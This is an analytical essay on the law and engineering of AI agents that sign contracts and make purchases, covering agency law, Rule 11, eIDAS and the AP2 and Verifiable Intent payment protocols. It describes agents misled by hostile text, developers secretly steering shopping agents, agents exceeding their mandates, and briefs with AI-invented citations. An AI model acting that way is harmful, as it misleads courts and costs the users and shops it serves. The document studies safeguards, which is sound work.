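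The knowledge requirement complicates Hoffman's example of the company whose purchasing agent accepted an unwanted clause. The staff seemed to ratify the orders by paying the invoices, but if none of them had read the clause, the company could argue that it ratified only what it knew about. The suppliers would answer that a company that chooses to pay invoices without checking the terms has accepted the risk of unwanted ones. The suppliers' argument is stronger, particularly if the terms were attached to the orders.

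### Why software is not a legal agent

Strictly, none of these doctrines applies to software, because agency is a relationship between persons who must both consent to it. In *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute wrote that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and that programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) describes this as the apparent consensus but finds its support rather thin. The Institute cited a single article and overlooked earlier work that argued the opposite. The words "at present" also allow the Institute to change its position later. Some scholars Kolt cites think agency law suits AI agents well, because it already provides for representatives who have discretion and sometimes defy instructions. Others think it would only complicate the law's response to unexpected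 behaviour by software.

The debate is older than language models. In *Spirits in a Material World*, Kerr (1999) accepted that software was not a legal person and could not intend to contract, but he preferred rules based on agency to the draft statutes of the time, which treated programs as extensions of their users. A court can adopt part of his approach by using the agency rules on authority to decide how far a tool's output binds its user, without calling the software an agent.

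Kolt finds the agency rules useful because instructions are nearly always incomplete. He imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, without specifying the platform, the goods or the customers. A human representative given such instructions must reasonably infer what the principal wants, and must sometimes ask. Kolt would like AI agents to do something similar. However, he uses agency law to study the problem and does not examine whether courts should apply it to software. He also doubts that incentives, monitoring and penalties, the usual means of controlling human representatives, will work on AI agents.

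Desai and Riedl agree that a program does not fear a lawsuit. They would use agency law only by analogy, as a list of harms for engineers to prevent. An agent can't buy anything unless the seller's systems cooperate, so those systems can check who the principal is and what the agent may do before the sale goes through. They believe these checks can control software more reliably than the threat of liability controls people. They also criticize Kolt for focusing on harm to principals and neglecting the third parties who deal with agents.

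That criticism is fair with respect to attribution, since the dispute usually begins with a third party who wants to be paid. But checks by the seller can prevent only some disputes. If the seller skipped the check, or checked a limit that didn't address return charges, a court still needs a rule about authority, and the agency rules are the most developed ones available.

Desai and Riedl also resist the comparison with human agents because a company might use it to avoid responsibility. Air Canada tried something like this in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). Its chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, and the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The Canadian tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument. The case concerned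 wrong information, not a signature, but it suggests that courts will be reluctant to let a business avoid responsibility by blaming its own software.

Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar whom Kolt quotes, raises the strongest objection to using agency law. A principal is not liable for acts beyond a representative's actual or apparent authority. The third party can then usually sue a human representative, but an AI agent has no money and no legal existence. If courts adopt only the limits on authority, the shop bears the loss whenever an agent exceeds limits the shop could not see. If they treat the agent purely as a tool, the woman bears the loss, however absurd the purchase.

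Neither approach applies to the company that built the agent, although that company may have influenced the purchase more than the woman did. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a developer that uses instructions the user never sees to make a shopping agent favour retailers who share revenue with the developer. The legal scholar Christina Lee calls such developers "shadow principals" and argues that agency law has no category for them.

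For most purchases, it makes no difference whether the software is treated as a tool or an agent. If it stays within recorded limits and accepts ordinary terms, the contract binds the user under either theory. The theories diverge when the software exceeds those limits. If the shop could see the limit, agency principles favour the user, as does the rule about unwelcome terms in section 211(3) of the contracts *Restatement*. If the limit was hidden from the shop, the UETA comment about tools favours the shop, as does the fact that only the user could have disclosed the limit.

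These answers come from common law. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) criticizes the wider debate for relying on the common law of principal and agent and leaving out civil, religious and customary systems. International bodies have tried to write rules that do not depend on common-law agency.

### Actions that nobody expected

The United Nations adopted a convention on electronic communications in international contracts in 2005. Under article 12, which is close to section 14 of UETA, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what an automated system did. The convention does not cover purchases for personal or household use, so it would not apply to the bicycle. It was in force in 18 countries when UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024.

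The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it, but it is the most detailed attempt so far to state whose act an automated contract is. UNCITRAL's earlier texts were written for parties who programmed or operated their own systems, or had someone do so for them. The 2024 text allows for people who use systems that other companies run and that they have little control over. This fits the woman with the bicycle much better than UETA's stock computer example does.

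Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an action. Otherwise, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". UNCITRAL's guide to the law lists factors for identifying that person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, and who benefited from the action. The woman started the task, set the limits and received the bicycle, so she is the user even though a company operates the agent. The action is attributed to her even though she was unaware of the individual steps. She keeps any claim she may have against the company.

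Under Article 7(3), a person cannot deny attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected, which would be the most natural defence. By contrast, under section 25 of South Africa's 2002 Act, a message from an automatic system is not the user's if the system "did not properly execute" its programming. That exception suits a stock-control computer that orders a thousand tyres because of a fault. It is much harder to apply to a language model, which can produce a bizarre answer while running exactly as built.

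Under UNCITRAL's article 8, which countries may choose not to adopt, the other party cannot rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The article covers programming errors and interference by outsiders as well as the ordinary unpredictability of AI. According to the guide, an action counts as unexpected if the user, had she known of it, would not have made the contract or would have insisted on fundamentally different terms.

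Article 8 gives roughly the same results as section 211(3) for both the return charge and the maintenance plan, but the user has to meet an extra condition. Besides showing that the shop should have known she would object, she must show that she could not reasonably have foreseen the action. As people hear more about agents that buy the wrong thing, it becomes harder for any user to claim that a wrong purchase was unforeseeable.

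A court can also apply Article 8 to an AI agent without searching for a programmer who had the particular contract in mind. That avoids a difficulty in *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore case about mispriced cryptocurrency trades. The parties disputed only whether a mistake undid the trades, not whose trades they were. The majority looked to the programmer's knowledge. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and Article 8 is closer to his approach.

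Businesses that trade regularly can settle much of this in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard European terms for that purpose, although the European Law Institute had not approved the May draft. A consumer whose agent picks an unfamiliar shop has no earlier contract with that shop to settle these questions.

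### The AI AGENT Act

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), a bill on consumer agents, on July 21, 2026. It would require large online platforms to let users delegate their access to registered agents, on the same terms the users have. Warner's *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (2026), published in June, defined such an agent as software that a user has expressly authorized to act in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner".

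The bill would make attribution easier to prove. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), agents would have to keep auditable, real-time records of their actions and follow their users' instructions and expectations. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would identify or develop standards for verifying an agent's identity and the limits of the user's consent. A shop with access to an agent's records could supply much of the explanation that was missing in *Ruiz* and *Fabian*. Agents would enter platforms through a separate channel, which should also help a platform tell an agent from its user.

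However, the firm notes that the bill does not address when an agent can legally bind its user, or allocate losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and agent companies when an authenticated agent acts without authority. The firm gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than she expected. Under the bill she could find out what her agent did, but whether she had to pay the hotel would still depend on state contract law and the agency rules that courts choose to borrow. In July the bill was pending before the Senate Commerce Committee. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027.

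## Signatures that require the signer's own knowledge, decision or control

A person who signs a contract mostly tells the other side that she accepts its terms, not that she has checked them, so the woman with the bicycle can owe a return charge she never read about. Other signatures are also claims about the signer's own knowledge, decision or control. A lawyer who signs a federal court filing certifies that she has looked into it, and a president who signs a bill approves it personally. Under European Union law, a person who makes an advanced electronic signature must be able to keep control of the key. An AI agent can produce the mark in each case, but the claim may then be false, even if the principal approved the agent's work in advance.

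### What a lawyer certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers papers that lawyers file in American federal courts. In *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, Judge Choe-Groves (2026) describes the lawyer's duty under the rule as "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" into the facts and legal arguments before filing.

A lawyer cannot pass this duty to someone else. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), a lawyer had repeatedly accused his opponents of forging his client's signatures without investigating enough, and the trial court ordered his firm to pay $100,000. The Supreme Court held that the trial court could punish only the lawyer who signed, not his firm. Justice Scalia wrote that Rule 11 departs from the usual assumption that people can delegate, and that by signing, the lawyer represents that "he personally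 has applied his own judgment". So although agency rules may bind the woman to her agent's click, a lawyer cannot rely on them to satisfy Rule 11.

In 1989, a signature under the rule also certified that the signer had read the paper. The current text, which dates from 1993, drops the wording about reading and normally makes the firm share responsibility, but it keeps the duty to inquire.

A client who signs has a similar duty. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), a publisher accused a competitor of copying its directory, citing ten entries in which it said it had planted mistakes. A judge's clerk spent an hour on the telephone and found that nine of the ten contained no mistake. In an opinion by Justice O'Connor, the Supreme Court upheld sanctions against the publisher, whose president had signed one of the papers, because it had not made a reasonable inquiry, even though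 it had acted in good faith.

### Briefs that nobody checked

Rodriguez (2026) writes that federal courts have struggled with invented legal authorities since generative AI reached the public in late 2022. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), a patent case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, five lawyers had signed briefs. One of them had used AI for research and drafting and had not checked the authorities it produced. The main brief cited *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, which does not exist. The case number given for it was that of a Social Security appeal the same judge had handled. Several quotations attributed to real cases were also invented.

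The lead lawyer had not looked at the briefs before filing. The local lawyer in Kansas had read both in full on the day they were due, but he had trusted the drafters to get the citations right. The court found that all five lawyers had violated Rule 11. It released one from further sanctions and punished the others in proportion to their roles.

The local lawyer did more than most people do before they sign a contract, but it was not enough. Reading a brief shows whether the argument makes sense, but someone has to look up the cited cases to confirm that they exist. The inquiry that Rule 11 requires therefore depends on what could be wrong with the paper, and an AI draft may cite authorities that don't exist.

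Judges have been more lenient with lawyers who admit the problem. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a magistrate judge found three lawyers in breach of professional conduct rules over false citations. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but not on the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

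In *Disruptive Resources*, a lawyer edited an AI draft by jumping between sections and missed a page that proposed the wrong meaning for a patent term. His opponents spent time answering arguments that he later withdrew. Judge Choe-Groves chose not to sanction him because he had disclosed the errors quickly and not been evasive, but she warned that another AI mistake in the case might lead to sanctions. Her leniency concerned the penalty and does not imply that a lawyer may sign pages without reading them.

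A client can lose a case without a decision on its merits because of papers that only the lawyer signed. The National Law Review reports that Judge Failla entered default judgment against a client whose lawyer kept filing unchecked AI-generated papers after court orders and threats of sanctions.

Suppose a lawyer tells an agent to file any brief that passes an automatic citation check. The check may well be more reliable than a tired associate, and using it could count as part of a reasonable inquiry. But it would not test whether the brief's factual claims have support or whether the filing has a proper purpose. The lawyer's instruction cannot show that she looked into those questions, because the brief did not exist when she gave the instruction.

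### Robo-signed affidavits

A person who signs an affidavit swears to its contents, usually from personal knowledge. During the American foreclosure crisis, mortgage companies needed large numbers of affidavits stating what borrowers owed. One GMAC Mortgage employee testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, or roughly one per working minute. In a Maine case, he said he checked little beyond the borrower's name and the figures, and did not sign in front of the notary who certified his oath. The practice became known as robo-signing.

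The mortgage companies argued that these were mostly paperwork defects, since the borrowers generally had stopped paying. But even when a borrower had stopped paying, the affidavit was false about what the signer knew. Many courts decide foreclosures without a trial if the borrower does not dispute the affidavit, so the signer's oath may be the only check on the lender's figures.

In February 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers reached a settlement with the federal government and 49 states over false affidavits and other misconduct, including mishandled requests to modify loans. The settlement required the companies to base future affidavits on personal knowledge and a review of the loan records. It was worth about $25 billion across all the misconduct, mostly in relief for borrowers, such as reduced loan balances.

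An AI agent could compare every figure with the loan records, which the GMAC employee did not do. But if the agent then applied an employee's signature to a statement that she had personally reviewed the file, the statement would still be false, because she had not. An honest affidavit would describe what she does know, such as how the system gets its figures and how the company tests it. Federal evidence rules already let a qualified person certify that an electronic process produces accurate records, so she can vouch for the process without claiming to have inspected each result, unless the court requires a witness who has.

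### Who decides when a machine signs?

Some signatures record a decision that belongs to one person. Under the US Constitution, a president who approves a bill "shall sign it". *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that the president must personally decide to approve the bill but may direct a subordinate to affix his signature, for example with an autopen (a machine that reproduces signatures).

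The opinion relied on a common-law principle. In 1701 Chief Justice Holt held that if a man authorized someone else to endorse a bill of exchange in his name, it was "the same as if he had done it himself". The authorized person could often also decide whether to sign. The Office of Legal Counsel reasoned that if the law generally lets people delegate both the decision to sign and the act of signing, it must also let them delegate the act alone.

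Earlier government opinions considered what an official must still do when someone else affixes the signature. In 1824, a Treasury secretary was too ill to write, and Attorney General Wirt allowed him to use a stamp. Wirt assumed that the secretary could see what was happening, "so that one paper cannot be passed upon him for another". A 1917 opinion let the Bureau of Engraving and Printing put an official's signature on farm loan bonds that he had identified by number or other description. The signature had to be his "own conscious and deliberate act", and he had to satisfy himself that the certificate on the bonds was true.

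In 1954, the department proposed that the president could sign one memorandum naming a group of people to be US marshals, and a machine could then put his signature on each of their commissions. The president would be approving the commissions in advance and in bulk, but he would still have chosen every person on the list. If he instead approved "anyone suitable", somebody else would be choosing the marshals. The woman's limits are closer to this second case, because her agent still had to pick the bicycle and the shop. That is acceptable for shopping because nothing requires her to choose them personally.

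### The dispute over Biden's pardons

The distinction between deciding and signing became a political dispute after President Biden left office. In March 2025, President Trump posted that a group of Biden's last pardons were "VOID, VACANT, AND OF NO FURTHER FORCE OR EFFECT" (quoted by the Pacific Research Institute). Trump said that an autopen had signed them and that Biden had known nothing about them. He repeated the declaration that December. Green (2026), in *How Bulletproof Are Joe Biden's Pardons?*, an opinion article that sides with Trump, argues that no recordings, decision logs or witness statements show Biden ordered these pardons, though nobody denies he had the power to grant them. Green adds that Biden signed his son's pardon by hand.

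Biden told the *New York Times* in July 2025 that he had made every decision and that his staff used the autopen because there were so many documents. The newspaper also reported an email in which his chief of staff approved using the autopen for a list of pardons after a late meeting with Biden. The email is some evidence that Biden made the decision, though weaker than a note from him would be. For the large groups, Biden and his aides said that he had approved the standards for deciding who qualified, but not each name.

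Doubt about whether the president decided to grant these pardons is a greater weakness than the use of a machine to sign them. The Constitution requires the president to sign bills but does not mention signing pardons. In *Rosemond v. Hudgins* (2024), a federal appeals court held that clemency need not be in writing. The prisoner in that case claimed that Trump had commuted his sentence during a telephone call, but he lost because the evidence did not show that Trump had completed the decision.

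The group grants are harder to assess because a president can decide about a category of people without knowing their names. In 1977, President Carter pardoned Vietnam draft evaders without listing them all. Biden's staff made part of the decision if his standards left them room to judge who qualified. Otherwise, they only applied the standards. *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting* (Schemmel, 2026) reports internal emails showing that Justice Department officials struggled to interpret grants that had bypassed the usual office. That suggests some grants were unclear, but it does not establish that someone other than Biden made them.

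In practice, the pardons remain in effect. According to Green, no court had ruled on Trump's declaration by June 2026, and nobody had gone back to prison because of it. On July 29, Anthony Fauci, the former government scientist whom Biden had pardoned, invoked his right against self-incrimination more than 100 times at a Senate hearing. A pardon normally removes the risk of federal prosecution that justifies invoking this right. Raw Story's *Trump crippled GOP's Fauci hearing with 'baseless' voiding of Biden pardons* (2026) quotes a former prosecutor who argued that Trump's attempt to cancel the pardon had given Fauci grounds to invoke it.

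Bryant (2026), in *Trump Says He 'Respects' Biden's Anthony Fauci Pardon*, reports that later that day Trump said Fauci "was pardoned by Biden and I respect that". Charles (2026), in *Trump Just Said What He Will Do About Biden's Autopen Pardon*, reports that Trump still had doubts about the autopen but would not challenge the decision. His statement concerned one pardon and did not settle whether approving standards is enough for the other pardons.

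### Control of the key under eIDAS

The EU's eIDAS regulation of 2014 defines three levels of electronic signature. A simple signature can be a typed name or a click, if a person uses it to sign. An advanced signature must be made with a key that the signatory can control. It must also identify the signatory, be uniquely linked to that person, and reveal later changes to the data. A qualified signature is an advanced signature made with a certified device and backed by a certificate from a supervised provider. Only a qualified signature automatically has the same legal effect as a handwritten one throughout the EU.

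A court may not reject a signature solely because it is electronic or falls short of the qualified level. A European buying a bicycle online would rarely need a qualified signature, because most online purchases require no particular level. The level matters more when national law requires a written contract, as it does for some employment and credit agreements.

The regulation defines a signatory as a natural person, so neither a company nor an AI agent can be one. An organisation can instead use an electronic seal to confirm that a document came from it. A director can still sign for her company, but the signature is hers, and her authority to bind the company is a separate question. In contrast, the common law once required a representative signing a deed to use the principal's name and not their own. Office of Legal Counsel lawyers cite a line of cases applying this rule, going back to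 1614.

For an advanced signature, the signatory must be able to use the key "with a high level of confidence" under their "sole control". The regulation does not require the signatory to hold the key physically. Many people now use remote signing services, in which a provider keeps the key in tamper-resistant hardware in a data centre.

Suppose the woman wants to sign a lease through such a service. Her phone shows her the lease, and the service computes its hash. She approves it with a PIN and her phone, which together produce an authorization tied to her, her key and that hash. The provider's hardware checks the authorization and signs only the matching document. The provider's staff should not be able to use her key without her. The European standard for these services has two levels of assurance that the signer has sole control of her key, and the higher level requires the authorization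 to be tied to the data she is signing.

One authorization can cover a hundred documents if it includes all their hashes, much as the 1954 memorandum could cover a list of marshals. But it cannot include the hash of a contract an agent has not yet found. To get the signer's qualified signature on such a contract, the agent must either send her the final text or hold whatever she uses to approve documents.

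### Can an agent trigger a qualified signature?

Supporters of letting an agent sign can point out that the regulation requires the signatory to control the key but not to read the document carefully. A qualified device must not prevent her from seeing the data before signing, but nobody has to prove that she looked. If she can restrict the agent and switch it off at any time, she arguably controls the key as an employer controls a company car that someone else is driving.

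Italian law supports this argument. Its Digital Administration Code normally requires a signing device to show the signatory the document and request confirmation. It exempts signatures made by automatic procedure, which are valid if the signatory consented beforehand to its use. Businesses can use such procedures to sign large numbers of similar documents, such as invoices.

The company-car comparison is weak, though, because an employer doesn't claim to be the only person who can drive the car. An agent that holds the woman's PIN and can approve requests on her phone can sign whenever it likes, and so can anyone who takes over the agent. She can revoke the agent's access later, but she does not have sole control in the meantime. The Italian exception also arose for predictable procedures such as invoicing, not for software that chooses the contract.

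The signature's legal weight makes this more dangerous for her. In Germany, a valid qualified signature creates an appearance of authenticity, which she can overcome only with facts that raise serious doubt that she made the declaration. If she gave an agent the means to sign, she may struggle to raise that doubt, and the recipient may be unable to tell that a program approved the document.

The objections are stronger when the agent chooses the contract, at least outside national exceptions such as Italy's. The woman can avoid the problem by signing the limits, which she can read, with her qualified signature and letting the agent sign purchases with its own key. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes mandates signed with a qualified signature or an organisation's seal.

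Organisations can more easily use a seal, which belongs to a legal person such as a company or public body. An advanced seal requires only that the organisation can keep the key under its "control", not its "sole" control. A qualified seal creates a presumption that the data came from the organisation and has not changed. A company's server can therefore seal thousands of invoices overnight without implying that anyone approved each one. Whether a seal also commits the company to a contract depends largely on national law. A company that wants its purchasing agent to seal orders should say in its supplier contracts what the seal means.

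The table compares these signatures with an ordinary contract signature.

| Type of signature | What it asserts | Can prior approval of limits suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract signature | The person accepts the terms | Often, if the agent stays within its authority |
| Lawyer's signature under Rule 11 | The lawyer made a reasonable inquiry into this filing | No |
| Affidavit from personal knowledge | The witness knows the stated facts | No, but a witness may be able to swear to how a system works |
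| President's signature on a bill | The president approved this bill | No, though someone else may affix the signature |
| Autopen signature on a group pardon | The president decided to grant clemency | Possibly, if the president's criteria settle who qualifies |
| Qualified electronic signature | A named person signed with a key under their sole control | Doubtful if an agent chooses the document; Italy allows automatic procedures |
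| Electronic seal | The document came from the organisation and has not changed | Yes, if the organisation controls the key |

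## What the signed record binds the agent to

A person can often approve a purchase in advance by setting limits, but a shop or judge must later be able to check what the limits were and whether the agent kept to them. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* gives a detailed design for a record meant to show this.

AP2 assumes nobody can reliably stop hostile text from misleading a language model, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. It relies on ordinary software to check signed records at each step.

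### Roles and mandates

AP2 divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent finds the product, fills the cart and makes the purchase. The merchant supplies the final checkout and confirms that the agent may buy those items. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, confirms that the agent may use the person's card and releases a payment token limited to the purchase. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token matches the checkout before taking the money. The trusted surface shows the person what she is approving and gets her consent before creating a signed record.

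One company can fill several or all five of these roles. For example, the company that supplies the shopping agent might also run the wallet and the trusted surface. But the trusted surface must not use a language model, and every check must run in deterministic code. A shop can use a chatbot to talk to the agent, but the chatbot cannot decide whether a mandate is valid.

The person's approval consists of two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and with which card, and goes to the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor. Because the mandates are separate, the card company does not need to see the shopping list.

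Either mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase that the agent has not yet chosen, while a closed mandate approves one particular checkout. Merchants and payment companies always receive a closed mandate, along with the open mandate it is based on if the person was absent.

Version 0.1 of the protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, used an Intent Mandate, a Cart Mandate and a Payment Mandate. Studies of AP2 still use those names. The open Checkout Mandate now roughly corresponds to the Intent Mandate, and the closed Checkout Mandate to the Cart Mandate.

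### When the person approves the checkout

Suppose the woman buying a bicycle is at home when her agent finds one for $340. The agent fills a cart, and the shop returns a checkout with the shop's digital signature. The agent chooses a card from her wallet, drafts the closed Checkout Mandate and Payment Mandate, and passes them to the trusted surface. The trusted surface displays both mandates, prompts her for her fingerprint and signs them.

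The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and creates a payment token. The agent then sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop. The shop confirms that the mandate matches the checkout it issued and asks its processor to take the payment. The processor confirms that the payment belongs to that checkout. Finally, the shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

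The shop's signature protects the buyer. The shop signed the checkout before she approved it, so it can't credibly claim later that the price was $360. If the checkout promised free returns, she could use the shop's signature to prove it.

### When the agent signs alone

When the woman goes to work instead, the agent drafts open mandates in the morning. The trusted surface displays the limits, takes her fingerprint and signs the mandates. Each one contains the agent's public key.

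Four hours later, the agent reaches a checkout for $340. It selects the open mandates that apply, drafts closed mandates for this purchase and signs them with its private key. It sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, and the open and closed Checkout Mandates to the shop.

Each recipient first checks the signature on the open mandate. It then uses the agent's public key, which the open mandate contains, to check the closed mandate, and compares the purchase with the limits. The open mandate thus connects the agent's key to an approval given in the woman's name.

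Several fields hold these records together, as AP2 describes:

| Field | Where it appears | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `checkout_hash` | Closed Checkout Mandate | Contains the hash of the checkout that the shop signed |
| `transaction_id` | Closed Payment Mandate | Contains the same hash, which ties the payment to that checkout |
| `cnf` | Both open mandates | Names the agent's public key, so that only this agent can close the mandate |
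| `sd_hash` | Both closed mandates, when the agent signs | Contains the hash of the open mandate, which ties the purchase to those limits |
| `conditional_transaction_id` | Open Payment Mandate | Contains the hash of the open Checkout Mandate, which ties the spending limits to that shopping task |
| `exp` | Any mandate | Sets the time at which the mandate expires |

If someone changed the checkout after the agent signed, neither closed mandate would match it. A thief who copied the open mandates could not use them without the agent's private key.

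The protocol recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. The open mandates in the documentation's sample last one hour. The bicycle agent took four hours, so its mandates would need to last longer.

None of these fields prevents the agent from using the same limits twice. Two $340 bicycles would each fit under a $350 ceiling. AP2 therefore instructs the agent not to approve a second checkout until it receives a receipt showing that the first one failed, and it requires that these receipts be protected from tampering by the language model. Payment companies are allowed, but not required, to reject overlapping mandates. If two bicycles arrive, both purchases could have valid signatures, and the woman would have to show that she had approved only one.

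### Limits that software can check

Version 0.2 of AP2 defines two kinds of limit for a Checkout Mandate: a list of allowed merchants and a list of acceptable products with quantities. A Payment Mandate can restrict the amount, the payee, the card or account, the payment date and the company that starts a bank payment. It can also allow repeated payments within a total budget, for example monthly for up to a year. To enforce a budget, a payment company has to track the agent's earlier purchases.

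In one example from the documentation, a customer will accept red or blue shoes, together with one particular kind of socks. A checkout with the red shoes and the socks passes, but one with both pairs of shoes fails, as does one with shoes but no socks. The shop's software compares product codes and ignores descriptions.

The protocol therefore has no ready-made way to express "a folding bicycle". Before the woman leaves, her agent would have to either list acceptable models by their codes or leave out the product limit. A mandate with only a $350 ceiling would be valid for any product up to that price.

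Version 0.2 doesn't define a limit on return charges either. Developers can add new kinds of limit, but a recipient must treat any kind it does not recognise as failed. If the woman's mandate required free returns and the shop's software didn't recognise that limit, the shop would report it as unresolved, and the decision could go back to her. That is safer than ignoring the limit, but she would lose the convenience of having an agent.

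Even a price limit can be misread. AP2 defines the amount limit in cents, and its full sample mandate correctly writes $200 as 20000. A shorter example in the same documentation gives a maximum of 100.50, which software following the definition would read as about one dollar. Software written from only the shorter example might treat amounts as dollars and read 20000 as $20,000, a hundred times the intended limit.

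The $350 ceiling is in the open Payment Mandate, which goes to the payment companies. The shop receives the Checkout Mandate and may never see the ceiling, unless it processes its own payments or has an agreement to share the data. This weakens the woman's argument under section 211(3) of the contracts *Restatement* that the shop had reason to know she would refuse a maintenance plan that took her over $350. The shop can reply that nobody told it about the limit.

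The ceiling also applies only to the payment, not to the contract. If the terms committed her to $30 a month after the purchase, the first payment of $340 would still pass. The processor should refuse to let the shop reuse the payment token, which is good for only one checkout. But a refused payment does not cancel a debt, so the shop could still claim that she owed the money.

### Does the signature cover the return charge?

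Both closed mandates contain a hash of the checkout, so the agent's signature covers whatever the shop put in it. AP2 leaves those contents to the shopping protocol. The documentation's readable example of a checkout includes a "30-day returns" policy. If a shop included its 20 percent charge in the same way, it could prove that the agent had signed a record containing the charge.

The documentation also prints that checkout in encoded form. The decoded version contains no return policy, only links to the shop's privacy policy and terms of service. A hash of a link covers the web address but not the page's contents, so a shop could rewrite its terms without invalidating any signature. If the charge appeared only on the linked page, the shop would need other evidence of the page's contents that day, such as an archived copy.

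In either case, the charge passes every check because the woman's limits include no rule about returns. A valid mandate is therefore not evidence that she or any software considered the charge.

### Whose key signs for the user?

The key that signs an open mandate may not belong to the user, even though the protocol calls the mandate "user-signed". AP2 allows two signing models. In one, an issuer whom the shop trusts gives the woman a digital credential, and her wallet signs with the credential's key after she consents. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after its trusted surface has obtained her consent. The company must prevent the agent from accessing that key.

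The second model is simpler for users because they don't need a credential beforehand, but every shop and payment company has to decide which agent companies to trust. The sample mandates in the documentation contain a key labelled as the agent provider's.

A signature from the agent company proves that the company vouched for the woman's consent, which is useful but second-hand evidence that she consented. In *Ruiz* and *Fabian*, businesses lost because they could not explain how an electronic signature came to be the person's act. A shop that relies on the agent company's key would need the company's help to explain the fingerprint check and show whose phone ran it. The signature would also be hard to treat as the woman's own advanced signature under eIDAS, because she does not control the company's key.

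### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026) announced a related system that Mastercard developed with Google. The system links the cardholder's identity, their instructions and the agent's action in one record. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) describes how it does this with up to three linked credentials.

A credential provider issues the first credential, which lasts about a year. It contains the public key of the user's device and details such as her email address and the last four digits of the card. The device signs the second credential. If the user is present, this credential contains the final purchase and lasts about 15 minutes. If she leaves the agent to shop alone, it contains her limits and the agent's public key, and lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.

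The agent signs the last credential only when it shops alone. That credential has one part for the card network and another for the shop, each valid for about five minutes. Both parts contain the same hash of the checkout, as AP2's closed mandates do.

The identity credential gives a shop better evidence of whose device approved the limits than a signature from the agent company would. A disadvantage is that the limits stay valid for a long time. A woman who approves a bicycle purchase on the first of the month may no longer need to buy one by the twentieth because she has borrowed one, but her agent could still hold a valid approval.

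Mastercard says that software can enforce the credentials' limits on the amount, the payee and the merchant, but that descriptive fields, such as a product's name, brand, colour or size, only provide "informational context". In one of its examples, a user asks for a racket and some balls for under $300 from Tennis Warehouse. Software can confirm the shop and the total, but if the user had described the racket she wanted, a valid record would not prove that the agent bought one matching the description.

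The draft also leaves out key management, the enrolment of credential providers, dispute resolution and compliance with payment regulations. Fourez is more optimistic and promises a clear audit trail that lets everyone resolve a dispute quickly and fairly. The trail should help show who signed what, but the draft has no rule for deciding who pays when the agent buys the wrong racket.

Google and Mastercard have contributed both systems to the FIDO Alliance. Kaushik describes their work as complementary, with AP2 covering how companies communicate a user's consent and Verifiable Intent covering how they represent that consent as evidence. According to AP2, two FIDO working groups, one on authentication for agents and one on payments, will continue standardizing the payment protocol. Mastercard's specification was still a version 0.1 draft in April 2026. Neither that draft nor version 0.2 of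 AP2 is a finished FIDO standard.

Standardization could matter to users as well as engineers. Kaushik warns that without coordination, protocols will represent consent and limits in different ways. One system could then enforce a product description that another treats only as a note, even though the user approved the same words.

### Mandates for organisations

At a company that uses agents, the person who grants authority may later lose it. If a purchasing manager signs an agent's limits on Monday and leaves the company on Wednesday, her signature will still verify on Thursday. Two proposals from 2026 address this problem differently.

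Racioppi's Mandato puts a checkpoint between a company's agents and the software tools they use to place orders or change records. A manager signs a mandate that names the agent, the tools it may use, the values it may enter and the period in which it may act. She also marks each kind of action as automatic, subject to confirmation or forbidden.

For example, she might let the agent order up to €2,000 of paper automatically but order computers only with confirmation. The checkpoint, which makes its decisions without a language model, would let through a €1,800 order for paper. It would hold an order for a laptop and show a manager the order and the clause requiring confirmation. It would block an order for a car, because nothing in the mandate allows one.

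An agent may pass its authority to another agent if the mandate permits this, but it can't pass on more than it has. In Racioppi's notation, the second agent's permissions must fall within the first agent's (Σ′ ⊆ Σ), its conditions must include all of the first agent's (Γ′ ⊇ Γ), and its period of validity must fall within the first agent's (V′ ⊆ V). An action that needed confirmation can't become automatic further down the chain. AP2's current specification doesn't cover delegation between agents.

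Mandato records every decision in a log. Each entry contains a hash based on the one before it, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain. An outside service periodically timestamps the log. Racioppi acknowledges that a dishonest company could still suppress entries before the next timestamp.

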